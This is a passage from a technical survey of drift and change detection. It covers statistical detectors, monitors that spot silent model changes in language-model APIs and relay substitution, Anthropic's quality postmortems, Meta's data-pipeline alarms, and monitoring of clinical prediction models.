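The settings that Cerqueira and colleagues listed for Page–Hinkley may explain why tuning did not help it. They conclude instead that the detector has fundamental limitations. The forgetting factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.999, and the alarm threshold was at least 30. With a forgetting factor a, the detector's sum can never exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 10 for a = 0.9. Half of the possible combinations had a factor of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9 and could therefore never raise an alarm. With a factor of 0.99, an alarm would require a sustained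 rise in the error rate of more than 30 percentage points. The list did not include the default factor of 0.9999.

Page–Hinkley also did poorly at its default settings in that benchmark, and the acceptance window may be one reason. The error rate must rise by about 11 percentage points for the detector's sum to reach 50 within 500 observations, but only by about 3 points for it to do so within 2,500. A slow detection that falls outside a short window counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

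A detector's performance also depends on the learner it is paired with. When Cerqueira and colleagues swapped labels in the electricity data, Page–Hinkley had an F1 of 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, which combines many models. SEED's F1 was at least 0.50 with all five learners tested, which makes its high rank more convincing.

The composite score used by Iovine and colleagues favours Page–Hinkley because it rewards a low share of false alarms. Oda's requirement that there be no false alarms has the opposite effect, because meeting it means raising the threshold, which makes small changes harder to detect. SEA changes are small and, without retraining, reduced average accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 26 for STAGGER.

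None of these comparisons sets all detectors to the same expected run time before a false alarm. Oda's calibration comes closest, but a few streams of 20,000 observations will usually produce no false alarms whether a detector averages one every 500,000 observations or one every 50 million. The stricter detector will then look slower, and the comparison won't show that it raises fewer false alarms.

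The best threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no single threshold gives the best model accuracy for every dataset, model and method of adaptation. Even a detector that finds every change immediately and never raises a false alarm may not give the best accuracy, because retraining after a slight change can discard useful knowledge.

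Their own method responds to an alarm by running three models side by side for a while. One adapts to data from just before the alarm, another to data from the time of the alarm, and the third stays unchanged. If the unchanged model does best, the method treats the alarm as false and raises the threshold. On flight data, this reduced the alarms of one version of HDDM from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. The gain shows that the original threshold was unsuitable for retraining on these data, but not that the 33 eliminated alarms were false.

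### Is drift detection well posed?

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that better benchmarks cannot solve a basic problem with drift detection. A detector compares samples from two periods, and its result depends on where the boundary between them is set. Choosing the right boundary would require knowing when the distribution changed, which is what the detector is meant to detect.

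In one example, the mean of a normal distribution rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If a detector splits this window in the middle, the average is about 2.5 in the first half and 7.5 in the second. Neither matches the mean at the start or the end. Moving the split closer to one end improves the estimate for that end and worsens the estimate for the other. Wherever the split is, the two averages differ by about 5, half the true difference between start and end.

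Gower-Winter and colleagues also object that operators can seldom verify an alarm, because the real change points are unknown and better accuracy after retraining does not prove that a change occurred, as Bifet had pointed out. They therefore ask whether detectors are needed to keep a model accurate. They compared 22 methods on 11 datasets. The methods included simple learners paired with detectors, and random forests that ignored drift and retrained at fixed intervals.

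A forest retrained on all data so far had a median rank of 3, compared with 9 for the best pairs of a detector and a simple learner. The adaptive random forest, which uses detectors to replace failing trees, had a median rank of 2, but it could learn after every observation. The retrained forest was more accurate on 8 of the 11 datasets when the adaptive forest had to update on the same schedule.

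Much of this difference comes from the type of model, as Gower-Winter and colleagues emphasise. Detectors did help when the learner was held fixed. A Hoeffding tree had a median rank of 13 both on its own and with resets at fixed intervals, but 9 with the best detectors. Retraining a forest on all the data also requires storing that data and obtaining a label for every observation, which the hospital in the first section could not do.

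The window dilemma is also less severe for detectors with a fixed reference set. The operator knows that the reference data come from before deployment, so choosing them does not require guessing when a change occurred. Whether recent data differ from that reference is a well-defined question, and the operator can measure the false-alarm rate on stored data that the detector has not used. The operator must still choose the length of the recent window, and a detected difference may still be harmless. Gower-Winter and colleagues want detectors to show where and how the data changed, which would help an operator decide what to do about an alarm.

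## Observations of language-model services

Many companies use large language models run by other companies. They send text to a provider over the internet and pay for every token (a word or piece of a word) sent or received. The provider can retrain the model, compress it to save money or move it to other hardware, and may not tell its customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions an operator adds to every conversation.

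Customers who want to detect such changes have to pay for test queries. One volunteer project, DailyBench, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Cheaper monitors need a test statistic that can detect a change from very few tokens.

### The probabilities of a single token

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Some services also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned these logarithms, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider.

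Log probabilities contain far more information than the token itself. Suppose a change lowers the probability of the most likely token from 60% to 55% and raises that of the second from 30% to 35%. A customer who sees only the tokens needs about 1,500 responses before the change and 1,500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at a 5% false-positive rate. A customer who sees the log probabilities can directly compare the values before the change (−0.51 and −1.20) with those after it (−0.60 and −1.05).

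A check for exact equality would raise constant false alarms, however. A provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and often on different machines, which slightly alters the calculation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore treat the log probabilities as random observations. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and repeat this N times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from a response, they give it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two periods:

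S = (1/n) Σ_i | ā_i − b̄_i |

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and ā_i and b̄_i are the mean log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. In the example with two tokens, S is about 0.12. To judge whether S is unusually large, the method pools all 2N responses and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups. The p-value is the share of splits whose S is at least as large as the observed S.

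### A benchmark of small changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured detection power by making known changes to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their benchmark, TinyChange, has 58 variants of each model. Some variants were trained for 1 to 512 extra steps, each on one conversation. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had between 0.1% and all of their weights removed. The researchers mixed the test prompts with simulated customer traffic to reproduce the usual fluctuations.

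For each variant, the researchers ran 1,000 tests comparing it with the original. For each original, they ran 1,000 tests comparing it with itself. Each test used ten responses per prompt from each side. The AUC measures how reliably the statistic is larger for changed models than for unchanged ones.

| Method | Tokens per test (sent, received) | AUC | Cost per year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
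| Log probabilities of one token | 28, 20 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 210,000, 9,900 | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD between texts of up to 50 tokens, 25 prompts | 29,000, 20,000 | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in average power. Log probabilities had the greatest advantage when changes were small. In the weight-deletion tests, they gave an AUC of at least 0.9 with about 0.1% of the weights deleted, while the algebra questions required about 6% and the MMD 50%.

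All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary training. Lengthening the prompt from 1.5 to 33 tokens improved the AUC by only about one percentage point.

The yearly costs assume that the monitor sends each prompt once an hour and that tokens cost $3 per million sent and $12 per million received. Ten new responses to a prompt therefore take ten hours to collect. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, still about a hundredth of the cost of the MMD method at one request per prompt.

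An AUC of 0.9 is also less useful for a continuous monitor than for a single test. If the statistic is normally distributed with the same spread before and after a change, a test with this AUC detects 57% of changes at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 10% at 0.1%. A monitor that runs 8,760 tests a year needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, or has to combine evidence over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement.

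### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

The same researchers then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they computed S for two adjacent windows, the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. Each window covers a full day, so a regular daily cycle in server load affects both equally.

In the field, they replaced the p-value with two conditions. They reported a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean, with the mean and standard deviation calculated over 100 values. The first condition filters out small shifts, and the second prevents false alarms at endpoints whose outputs always fluctuate. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the two-token example, where S was 0.12, would not trigger an alarm. The sensitivity measured on TinyChange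 therefore does not apply to the field results.

The windows also determine how long detection takes. After a sudden change, S rises for 24 hours as the newer window fills with changed responses, then falls over the next 24 as the older window fills with them too. If the full shift is 2.0, S passes 1.0 after about 12 hours. If a provider instead moves traffic to a new model at an even rate over ten days, adjacent windows never differ by more than about a tenth of the full shift, and the monitor will probably miss the change. Comparison with a fixed reference set would eventually show the whole shift.

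| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes involved models whose weights are public. Customers might expect such models to be especially stable, because anyone can download a fixed copy. OpenAI's endpoints had no alarms, although the average rate would have produced about six. OpenAI may have changed these models less often, or its changes may have been too small to trigger an alarm.

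Not every detected change matters to customers. At one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Conversely, the monitor would not detect a provider shortening answers at busy times if the first token stayed the same.

In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for some models accessed through OpenRouter, which would raise the yearly cost of hourly checks from $0.14 to about $1.70. A provider could also defeat the checks by recognising the test prompt and continuing to answer it with the old model.

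### Services that reveal no probabilities

Most endpoints return only text. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two most likely first output tokens have nearly equal probability (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

The method depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The model gives each token a score, and at temperature T the probability of a token is proportional to e^(score/T). If only two tokens are in contention and the first leads by a gap g, its probability is

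p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, unless the top scores are tied. Suppose a small change to the model raises the gap between the top two scores by 0.1. The table shows the probability of the first token before and after the change.

| Initial gap | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 50% → 52.5% | 50% → 73% | 50% → 99.995% |
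| 1 | 73% → 75% | 99.995% → 99.998% | 100% → 100% |

For a small increase δ in the gap, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one response is approximately

(δ/T)² · p(1 − p)

As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if the scores are tied, because p(1 − p) stays at 1/4. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially and the ratio goes to zero. The number of queries needed is inversely proportional to this ratio. With tied scores and a known starting distribution, about 1,100 queries at T = 1, or 11 at T = 0.1, give a 50% chance of detecting the change at a 5% false-positive rate. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove the general result for almost every direction in which a model's weights can change slightly.

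Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the fluctuations between requests make them fairly common. The method finds them by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes this check 75% of the time. The researchers found at least one border input at 78% of 131 endpoints. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so each model needs its own search.

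The simplest test raises an alarm if any token appears in the reference responses but not in the new ones, or the reverse. If k tokens are equally likely and the samples contain n₁ reference responses and n₂ new ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two equally likely tokens, 50 reference responses and three new ones, the false-alarm probability is 25%, the chance that all three new responses are the same. With ten new responses it falls to about 0.2%. If the changed model always gives one of the two old tokens, the probability of a miss is at most 2^(−n₁), where n₁ is the number of reference responses, so it is negligible for 50. The study also proves that with n reference responses and n new ones, no test can bring the sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities below 2^(−(n+1)).

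The benchmark used a cheaper version with five prompts and three new responses to each. Its statistic is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the token frequencies), averaged over the prompts. On an extended TinyChange with nine models, hourly checks costing $2.20 a year gave an AUC of 0.9, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of extra training. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The $2.20 pays for 15 new responses an hour, so the method costs only slightly more than using log probabilities with ten responses an hour.

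In the field study, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. If all five prompts are evenly split, the distance reaches 0.5 by chance in one test in 1,024, so four such days in a row are extremely unlikely without a change. But the rule takes at least four days to confirm a change, and it can miss small ones, such as when a prompt split 60:40 collapses onto its more common token and gives a distance of only 0.4.

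The rule found eight changes. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the provider began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two other alarms, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, concerned a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced a few days earlier, so these two providers may have made a similar replacement.

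### One-off tests of resold models

Some customers buy access through a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to other companies' models. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this substitution. The test is a one-off audit rather than a continuous monitor, so it has a false-positive rate but no expected run time or detection delay.

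The audit asks the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Language models have favourites in such lists, and the favourites differ between models. The auditor sends each of five prompts 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. A chi-squared test gives a p-value p_j for each prompt, and the audit combines them as

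C = (1/5) Σ_j tan(π(1/2 − p_j)), combined p-value = 1/2 − arctan(C)/π

This formula preserves strong evidence from a single prompt. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for every other, making 240 substitutions. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times, and did the same with new responses from the correct model as a control. The mean p-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001 for most substitutions, about 0.005 for the hardest pair to tell apart, and between 0.5 and 0.63 for the controls. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time $0.06 to $0.96 to collect the reference answers.

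For these four models, the share of correct decisions exceeded 99.5% with 50 responses per prompt. This average is a poor measure of false alarms because it covers 15 substitutes for every control. A test that always reported a substitution would score 93.75%. With ten responses per prompt, the score for one model, GLM-5.3, was lower than that, at 91.5%.

Hourly audits would cost about $26 to $420 a year. At the 5% significance level used, they would produce about 440 false alarms in that time.

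The audit also reacts to changes that leave the model untouched. Miao and colleagues kept the correct model but altered its settings in 26 ways, and ran 100 audits for each combination of model and setting. Under minor alterations, such as a neutral system prompt, audits still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least 69% of the time, but some alterations caused frequent rejections of the other three models. Instructions about the style or format of answers caused audits to reject DeepSeek's model 99% to 100% of the time. These rejections are false alarms if the customer wants to know whether the model has been substituted, but not if the customer wants to know whether the service's behaviour has changed.

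### Counting errors without a record of changes

Customers of a language-model service do not know when it actually changed, so they cannot count false alarms or misses. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. No provider has confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes.

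The field data put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Even if all 37 alarms were false, the rate would be only one per 1.2 endpoint-years, or about one per 10,000 hourly tests. In the later study, seven alarms lacked direct confirmation, so the rate was at most one false alarm per 174 endpoint-days. The data put no such limit on misses, because when a monitor raises no alarm, they don't show whether the service stayed the same or the monitor missed a change.

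The studies therefore relied on controls. The benchmarks measured the false-positive rate by testing each model against itself, and power by making deliberate changes. However, a benchmark can reproduce only the fluctuations its designers anticipate, so it may underestimate the false-positive rate for a real service, where traffic and hardware change. In the field, strict thresholds and the four-day rule made chance alarms unlikely. Agreement between endpoints is weaker evidence that a change was real. For example, two of the 37 suspected changes appeared in both the free and paid versions of the same endpoint.

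### Degraded responses at Anthropic

A provider has the record of changes that its customers lack, but it can still be slow to connect a fault with a change. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), published by Anthropic, describes three bugs that degraded the responses of its Claude models in August and September 2025. On August 5, Anthropic's system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the system distributed traffic increased this share, which had reached 16% by August 31.

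The other two bugs began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The other came from an error in a compiler, the software that translates code for the processors, and sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. The same prompt could succeed in one request and fail in the next.

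According to Anthropic, early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company began to investigate in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its benchmarks and safety evaluations had not detected the problem. McAllister says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer to a test question can still be correct. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

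Intermittent faults are hard to detect because the drop in overall accuracy can be as small as the chance variation between test runs. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a faulty server lowers this to 70%. If 16% of requests reach such a server, overall accuracy falls by 1.6 percentage points. Two runs of a 1,000-question test typically differ by about that much by chance. Detecting the drop 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 10,000 questions per run, or about four million if only 0.8% of requests are affected. A test sent only to the faulty servers needs about 300.

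Anthropic developed evaluations that better separate working from broken versions, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes into use. Such a check can have high power and few false alarms, because Thai characters, for example, are extremely rare in normal answers to English questions. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), the company said detailed reports from users helped it isolate the bugs.

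Similar difficulties returned in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes made in March and April. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third added an instruction to keep answers short. At first, neither staff use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. Engineers later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The changes did not affect the API, so an outside monitor that queried it would not have detected them.

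Anthropic now plans broader evaluations, waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable. A gradual rollout lets the provider compare users with and without a change at the same time, which removes the effect of other day-to-day variation. It also makes the change harder for a customer to detect by comparing one day's responses with the next day's.

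## Observations of working data pipelines

Few organisations that run their own models have published how well their monitors work. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of the 78 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live production.

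### A betting detector on five real streams

Conformal martingales, the detectors that bet on ranks, limit false alarms only if the data are exchangeable. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested this condition on five recorded data streams of 12,922 to 52,117 steps: two from electrical transformers and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. At each step, a large fixed model forecast the next 96 values, and a small adapter corrected the forecast using recent errors. The detector monitored the size of the errors relative to what the adapter expected. An alarm made the adapter learn faster for a while.

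The detector ranked each new error among the last 250. If p is the share of those errors that are at least as large as the new one, a bet pays

ε · p^(ε − 1)

where ε, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the bet favours large errors. With ε = 0.5, an error in the top 1% multiplies the gambler's money by 5, and a median error multiplies it by 0.71. The detector split its money among 19 values of ε, raised an alarm at 20 coins and started again after each alarm. The textbook version, which ranks each error among all earlier ones, raises an alarm in at most 5% of runs on exchangeable data. The version with a sliding window has no such proof, so Han and Qu had to check it by experiment.

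The study fixed its configuration, exclusion rules and success criteria before the runs so that the test could not be adjusted to the results. It used three forecasting models and three random seeds on each of five streams, giving 45 runs for each of three versions of the system: the full system, one that ignored the detector's alarms, and one with a different adapter. At a 5% false-alarm probability, about seven of the 135 runs should have had an alarm, but all of them did. The first alarm came after a median of 460 steps, and each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms.

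Real streams can change, so these alarms alone do not prove that the detector was wrong. Han and Qu therefore ran the same code on synthetic data that contained no change.

| Data | Runs with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| Five real streams | 135 of 135 |
| Independent synthetic errors, window full at the start | 0 of 60 |
| Independent synthetic errors, window empty at the start | 1 of 60 |
| Independent synthetic errors with many extreme values | 0 of 60 |
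| Full system forecasting a smooth pattern plus independent noise | 60 of 60 |

The first two synthetic tests gave the same counts for streams of 20,000 and 52,117 steps. Sixty runs are too few to confirm a 5% limit precisely, but they are enough to rule out a detector fault that would explain alarms in every run. In the last row, the data contained no change, yet each run had between 33 and 42 alarms, the first within 67 steps. The system's own errors were not exchangeable, but the experiment does not show which part of the system was responsible.

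The errors are dependent partly because successive forecasts overlap. Each forecast covers 96 steps, so two successive forecasts share 95 of their target values, and one unusual measurement can raise up to 96 successive errors. With ε = 0.5, seven successive errors in the top tenth multiply the gambler's money by about 25, which is enough for an alarm. If the errors were independent, the chance of seven given errors all being that large would be one in ten million, but with overlapping forecasts a single unusual hour can cause an alarm.

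Han and Qu also fed the same ranks to e-detectors, a different kind of betting detector, but these did not help. With a threshold of 10,000, the version that sums its bets should have raised between 1.3 and 5.2 alarms per run, depending on the stream's length, but it raised a median of 320. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), a study of the same failure, reports alarms on 78 of 90 streams from one adapter. A detector designed to tolerate dependence still raised alarms on four of five streams. The study also rules out a change in the inputs alone as the cause, a kind of change WATCH can adapt to.

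The alarms did harm because the system acted on them. During a difficult period in the weather stream, the detector raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps. With one forecasting model, the adapter's squared error peaked at 12 times the level it reached without the detector. With the other two models, the errors passed the study's safety limit in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this failure to a partial reset of the adapter's uncertainty estimates after each alarm. When the correct values arrived 96 steps late, no run failed in this way, but the final errors were still larger than without the detector. Even on synthetic streams with known changes, where alarms should help, the adapter took about 140 steps to recover with the detector and 117 without it.

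The useful part of the system limits how much any single extreme value can influence the adapter, and it does not depend on a guarantee about false alarms. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the traffic data with isolated spikes, the mean squared error rose by 373% without the limit and by 11% with it.

The 135 runs all come from five streams, and the seeds changed only the detector's random choices, so the runs are weaker evidence than 135 independent ones would be. The result is very clear for these streams, but an operator with independent observations might see few false alarms. Han and Qu recommend testing the complete system on data without a change before relying on the guarantee.

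### Failures worth an alarm at Instagram

Operators at Meta were concerned about corrupted data. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes models that Meta retrained automatically on each new batch of data, often every few hours or days. If an app update broke the sound, features such as "the user muted the video" became wrong, and the next model learned from them. Fixing such a bug often took longer than retraining, so the alarm had to block the new model before it went into use.

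Meta's first monitor alerted the engineer on duty when the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some engineers improved it by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took too much work and they eventually abandoned the method.

To design a new monitor, Shankar and colleagues first asked engineers which failures deserved an alarm. They settled on three: a rise in the model's prediction loss above its average over the previous seven days, predicted click probabilities that no longer matched actual clicks, and a fall in clicks below their seven-day average. A day counted as a failure if any of the three passed its threshold. The study used about a month of data from summer 2022 for each of two systems that predicted whether a user would click on recommended media. Each system had at least 20,000 features.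 An engineer checked that the failures were real problems that needed fixing.

| Severity | Rise in loss | Calibration error | Fall in clicks | Failure days, first system | Failure days, second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 33% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% | 44% |

The engineers considered a monitor useless if it missed many failures, so Shankar and colleagues lowered each method's threshold until it caught 90% of the failure days and measured its precision. Raising an alarm every day would give a precision equal to the share of failure days, which ranged from 17% to 59%. In the second system, even a perfect monitor would have at most roughly twice the precision of a daily alarm.

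The new method begins by summarising each day's data. For each feature, it stores a few statistics, such as the mean and the share of non-missing values, and expresses each as a z-score:

z = (today's value − mean of the last seven days) / standard deviation of the last seven days

If 98% of a feature's values are normally present, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a fall to 90% gives a z-score of −8. Daily summaries make this comparison practical, since one day's raw data can take up several petabytes. They also let the monitor compare a Sunday with earlier weekends instead of with an average over all days.

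Relying on summaries alone leaves too many false alarms. Because seven days give only a rough estimate of a feature's normal variation, about 600 of the 20,000 features would have a z-score beyond 3 on a given day even if all of them were stable and normally distributed. Many features are also nearly identical, such as whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so one harmless fluctuation can trigger several alarms.

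The method, called GATE, therefore groups correlated features and averages their absolute z-scores within each group for each of six statistics. It raises an alarm if the day's profile is far from those of the most similar earlier days without a failure. GATE had 2.9 times the precision of an existing method on the first system and 1.3 times on the second. The existing method also summarised each day's data but did not group features. Shankar and colleagues credit the grouping, but GATE also adjusted for recent variation and used different statistics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping.

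The small number of failures is a larger limitation. At the highest severity, the first system had about five failure days, so catching 90% of them meant catching all five. A single false alarm would lower the precision from 100% to 83%. The researchers also chose each threshold using known failures from the same month, whereas an operator must choose it in advance. At the highest severity, a simpler test that compared each feature's whole distribution matched GATE's precision, although it required far more computation.

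The groups also helped engineers find a fault when a model with more than 10,000 features had performed badly for several days. Most features had at least one unusual statistic, but the most unusual group was mostly audio features, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

Later work has not settled how to reduce false alarms in such systems. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that reported problems with alert quality or thresholds and 19 that addressed them in some way. They still list repeated and false alerts as an open problem, along with combining alerts from the same failure, which GATE's groups were meant to do. The most common complaint, in 31 sources, was that it was hard to find which part of a system had caused a problem.

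### When treatment changes the outcome

In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome used to check it. Suppose a model identifies patients with a 60% risk of nausea after surgery, and doctors give 80% of them a drug that halves the risk. Only 36% of the group then have nausea. Comparing predictions with outcomes would make the model appear to overstate the risk, although it is correct for patients who don't receive the drug.

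A simple remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, but who remains untreated depends on how much doctors trust the model. Suppose that, without the drug, nausea would affect 10% of 100 low-risk patients and 60% of 100 high-risk patients. The model predicts nausea only for the high-risk group, so it is wrong for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. If doctors treat 20% of the high-risk patients and none of the low-risk patients, the error rate among all untreated patients is 23%. If they treat 80% of the high-risk patients, it is 15%. The measured error rate can therefore rise because doctors trust the model less, even if the model has not deteriorated. Growing trust can also hide real deterioration. If the error rate among low-risk patients rose from 10% to 18% while treatment of high-risk patients rose from 20% to 80%, the error rate among all untreated patients would still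 fall from 23% to 22%.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) simulated such a change in trust in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. A CUSUM that monitored the overall error rate raised far more false alarms than intended. Their alternative compares untreated patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, the error rate among untreated high-risk patients stays at 40% however many others receive the drug. This method works if doctors' choices among patients with the same predicted risk are unrelated to what would happen without treatment, or if any bias from such a relationship stays constant over time. When they simulated this bias changing at the same moment as the model deteriorated, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%.

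Trust in the model also affects the detection delay. If a hospital sees 100 high-risk patients a week, treating 20% of them leaves 80 untreated patients whose outcomes the monitor can use, while treating 98% leaves only two. In simulations where the risk changed most for high-risk patients, greater trust lengthened the delay. It made little difference when the change also affected the patients with the lowest risk, because most of them remained untreated.

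Another common correction gives more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. If doctors treat 98% of a group, each untreated patient counts 50 times, so a few outcomes dominate the result. In the simulation where doctors trusted the model most, a monitor using this correction never detected the change, even though Feng and colleagues gave it the true treatment probabilities. The problem is worst for accurate models, since doctors have good reason to follow them.

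The researchers also applied their method to the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The model predicted nausea after surgery. Monitoring began with patients from December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020. By then, the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed both who had surgery and how healthy they were. Any of these changes could explain the alarm, but so could chance, since the researchers had allowed a 20% false-alarm probability. The detection delay cannot be measured because the true change point is unknown. There was no alarm when the model instead learned continually from new patients and monitoring began in October 2020.

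*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to monitor a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In its simulation, doctors use the prediction to decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. In 12 scenarios, the paper tests six monitors that correct for the prediction's influence on these decisions and one that ignores it. The control limits are set for a 10% probability of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

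The uncorrected monitor was the fastest when the change affected all patients, but one of the slowest in some other scenarios. It was fast partly because doctors' use of the model had already made the positive predictions look less accurate, which brought the monitor closer to an alarm before anything had changed. Among the corrected monitors, the most powerful one checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients.

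When a hospital assigns follow-up appointments at random, with known probabilities, it doesn't have to guess why doctors chose them. Random assignment sped up detection when the change concerned patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change concerned patients without one, because it left fewer patients in that group.

Both papers measure delay only in simulations, where the researchers decide how trust develops. The first cites some evidence from practice that clinicians' willingness to use warnings from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, depended on their earlier experience with it. A monitor that assumes constant treatment habits would be unreliable for such a system.

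### How engineers treat noisy alarms

Most evidence about how people react to false alarms comes from interviews. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintained machine-learning models at different companies. Nine described alerts on individual features and predictions, and many of these alerts went off while the model was working well. One engineer said they typically ignored most alerts and that 90% needed no immediate action. The engineer could recall only one alert in years that had required getting up at night.

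Engineers usually took responsibility for a model in shifts of 7 or 14 days. At one company, newcomers found their first two shifts so confusing that they first shadowed a colleague until they had learned the usual patterns of alerts. Experienced engineers preferred to sort the alerts themselves instead of silencing them, since they could learn something about the state of the system even from a false alarm. One engineer said that the hard part was setting the thresholds, because nobody knew how.

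One company had built a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the interview study, an engineer gives the example of an alert raised about 1,000 times and ignored 45% of the time, though these figures were a conversational illustration and not a measurement. Because such a filter learns from what engineers did, it may hide a type of alert that they have wrongly ignored.

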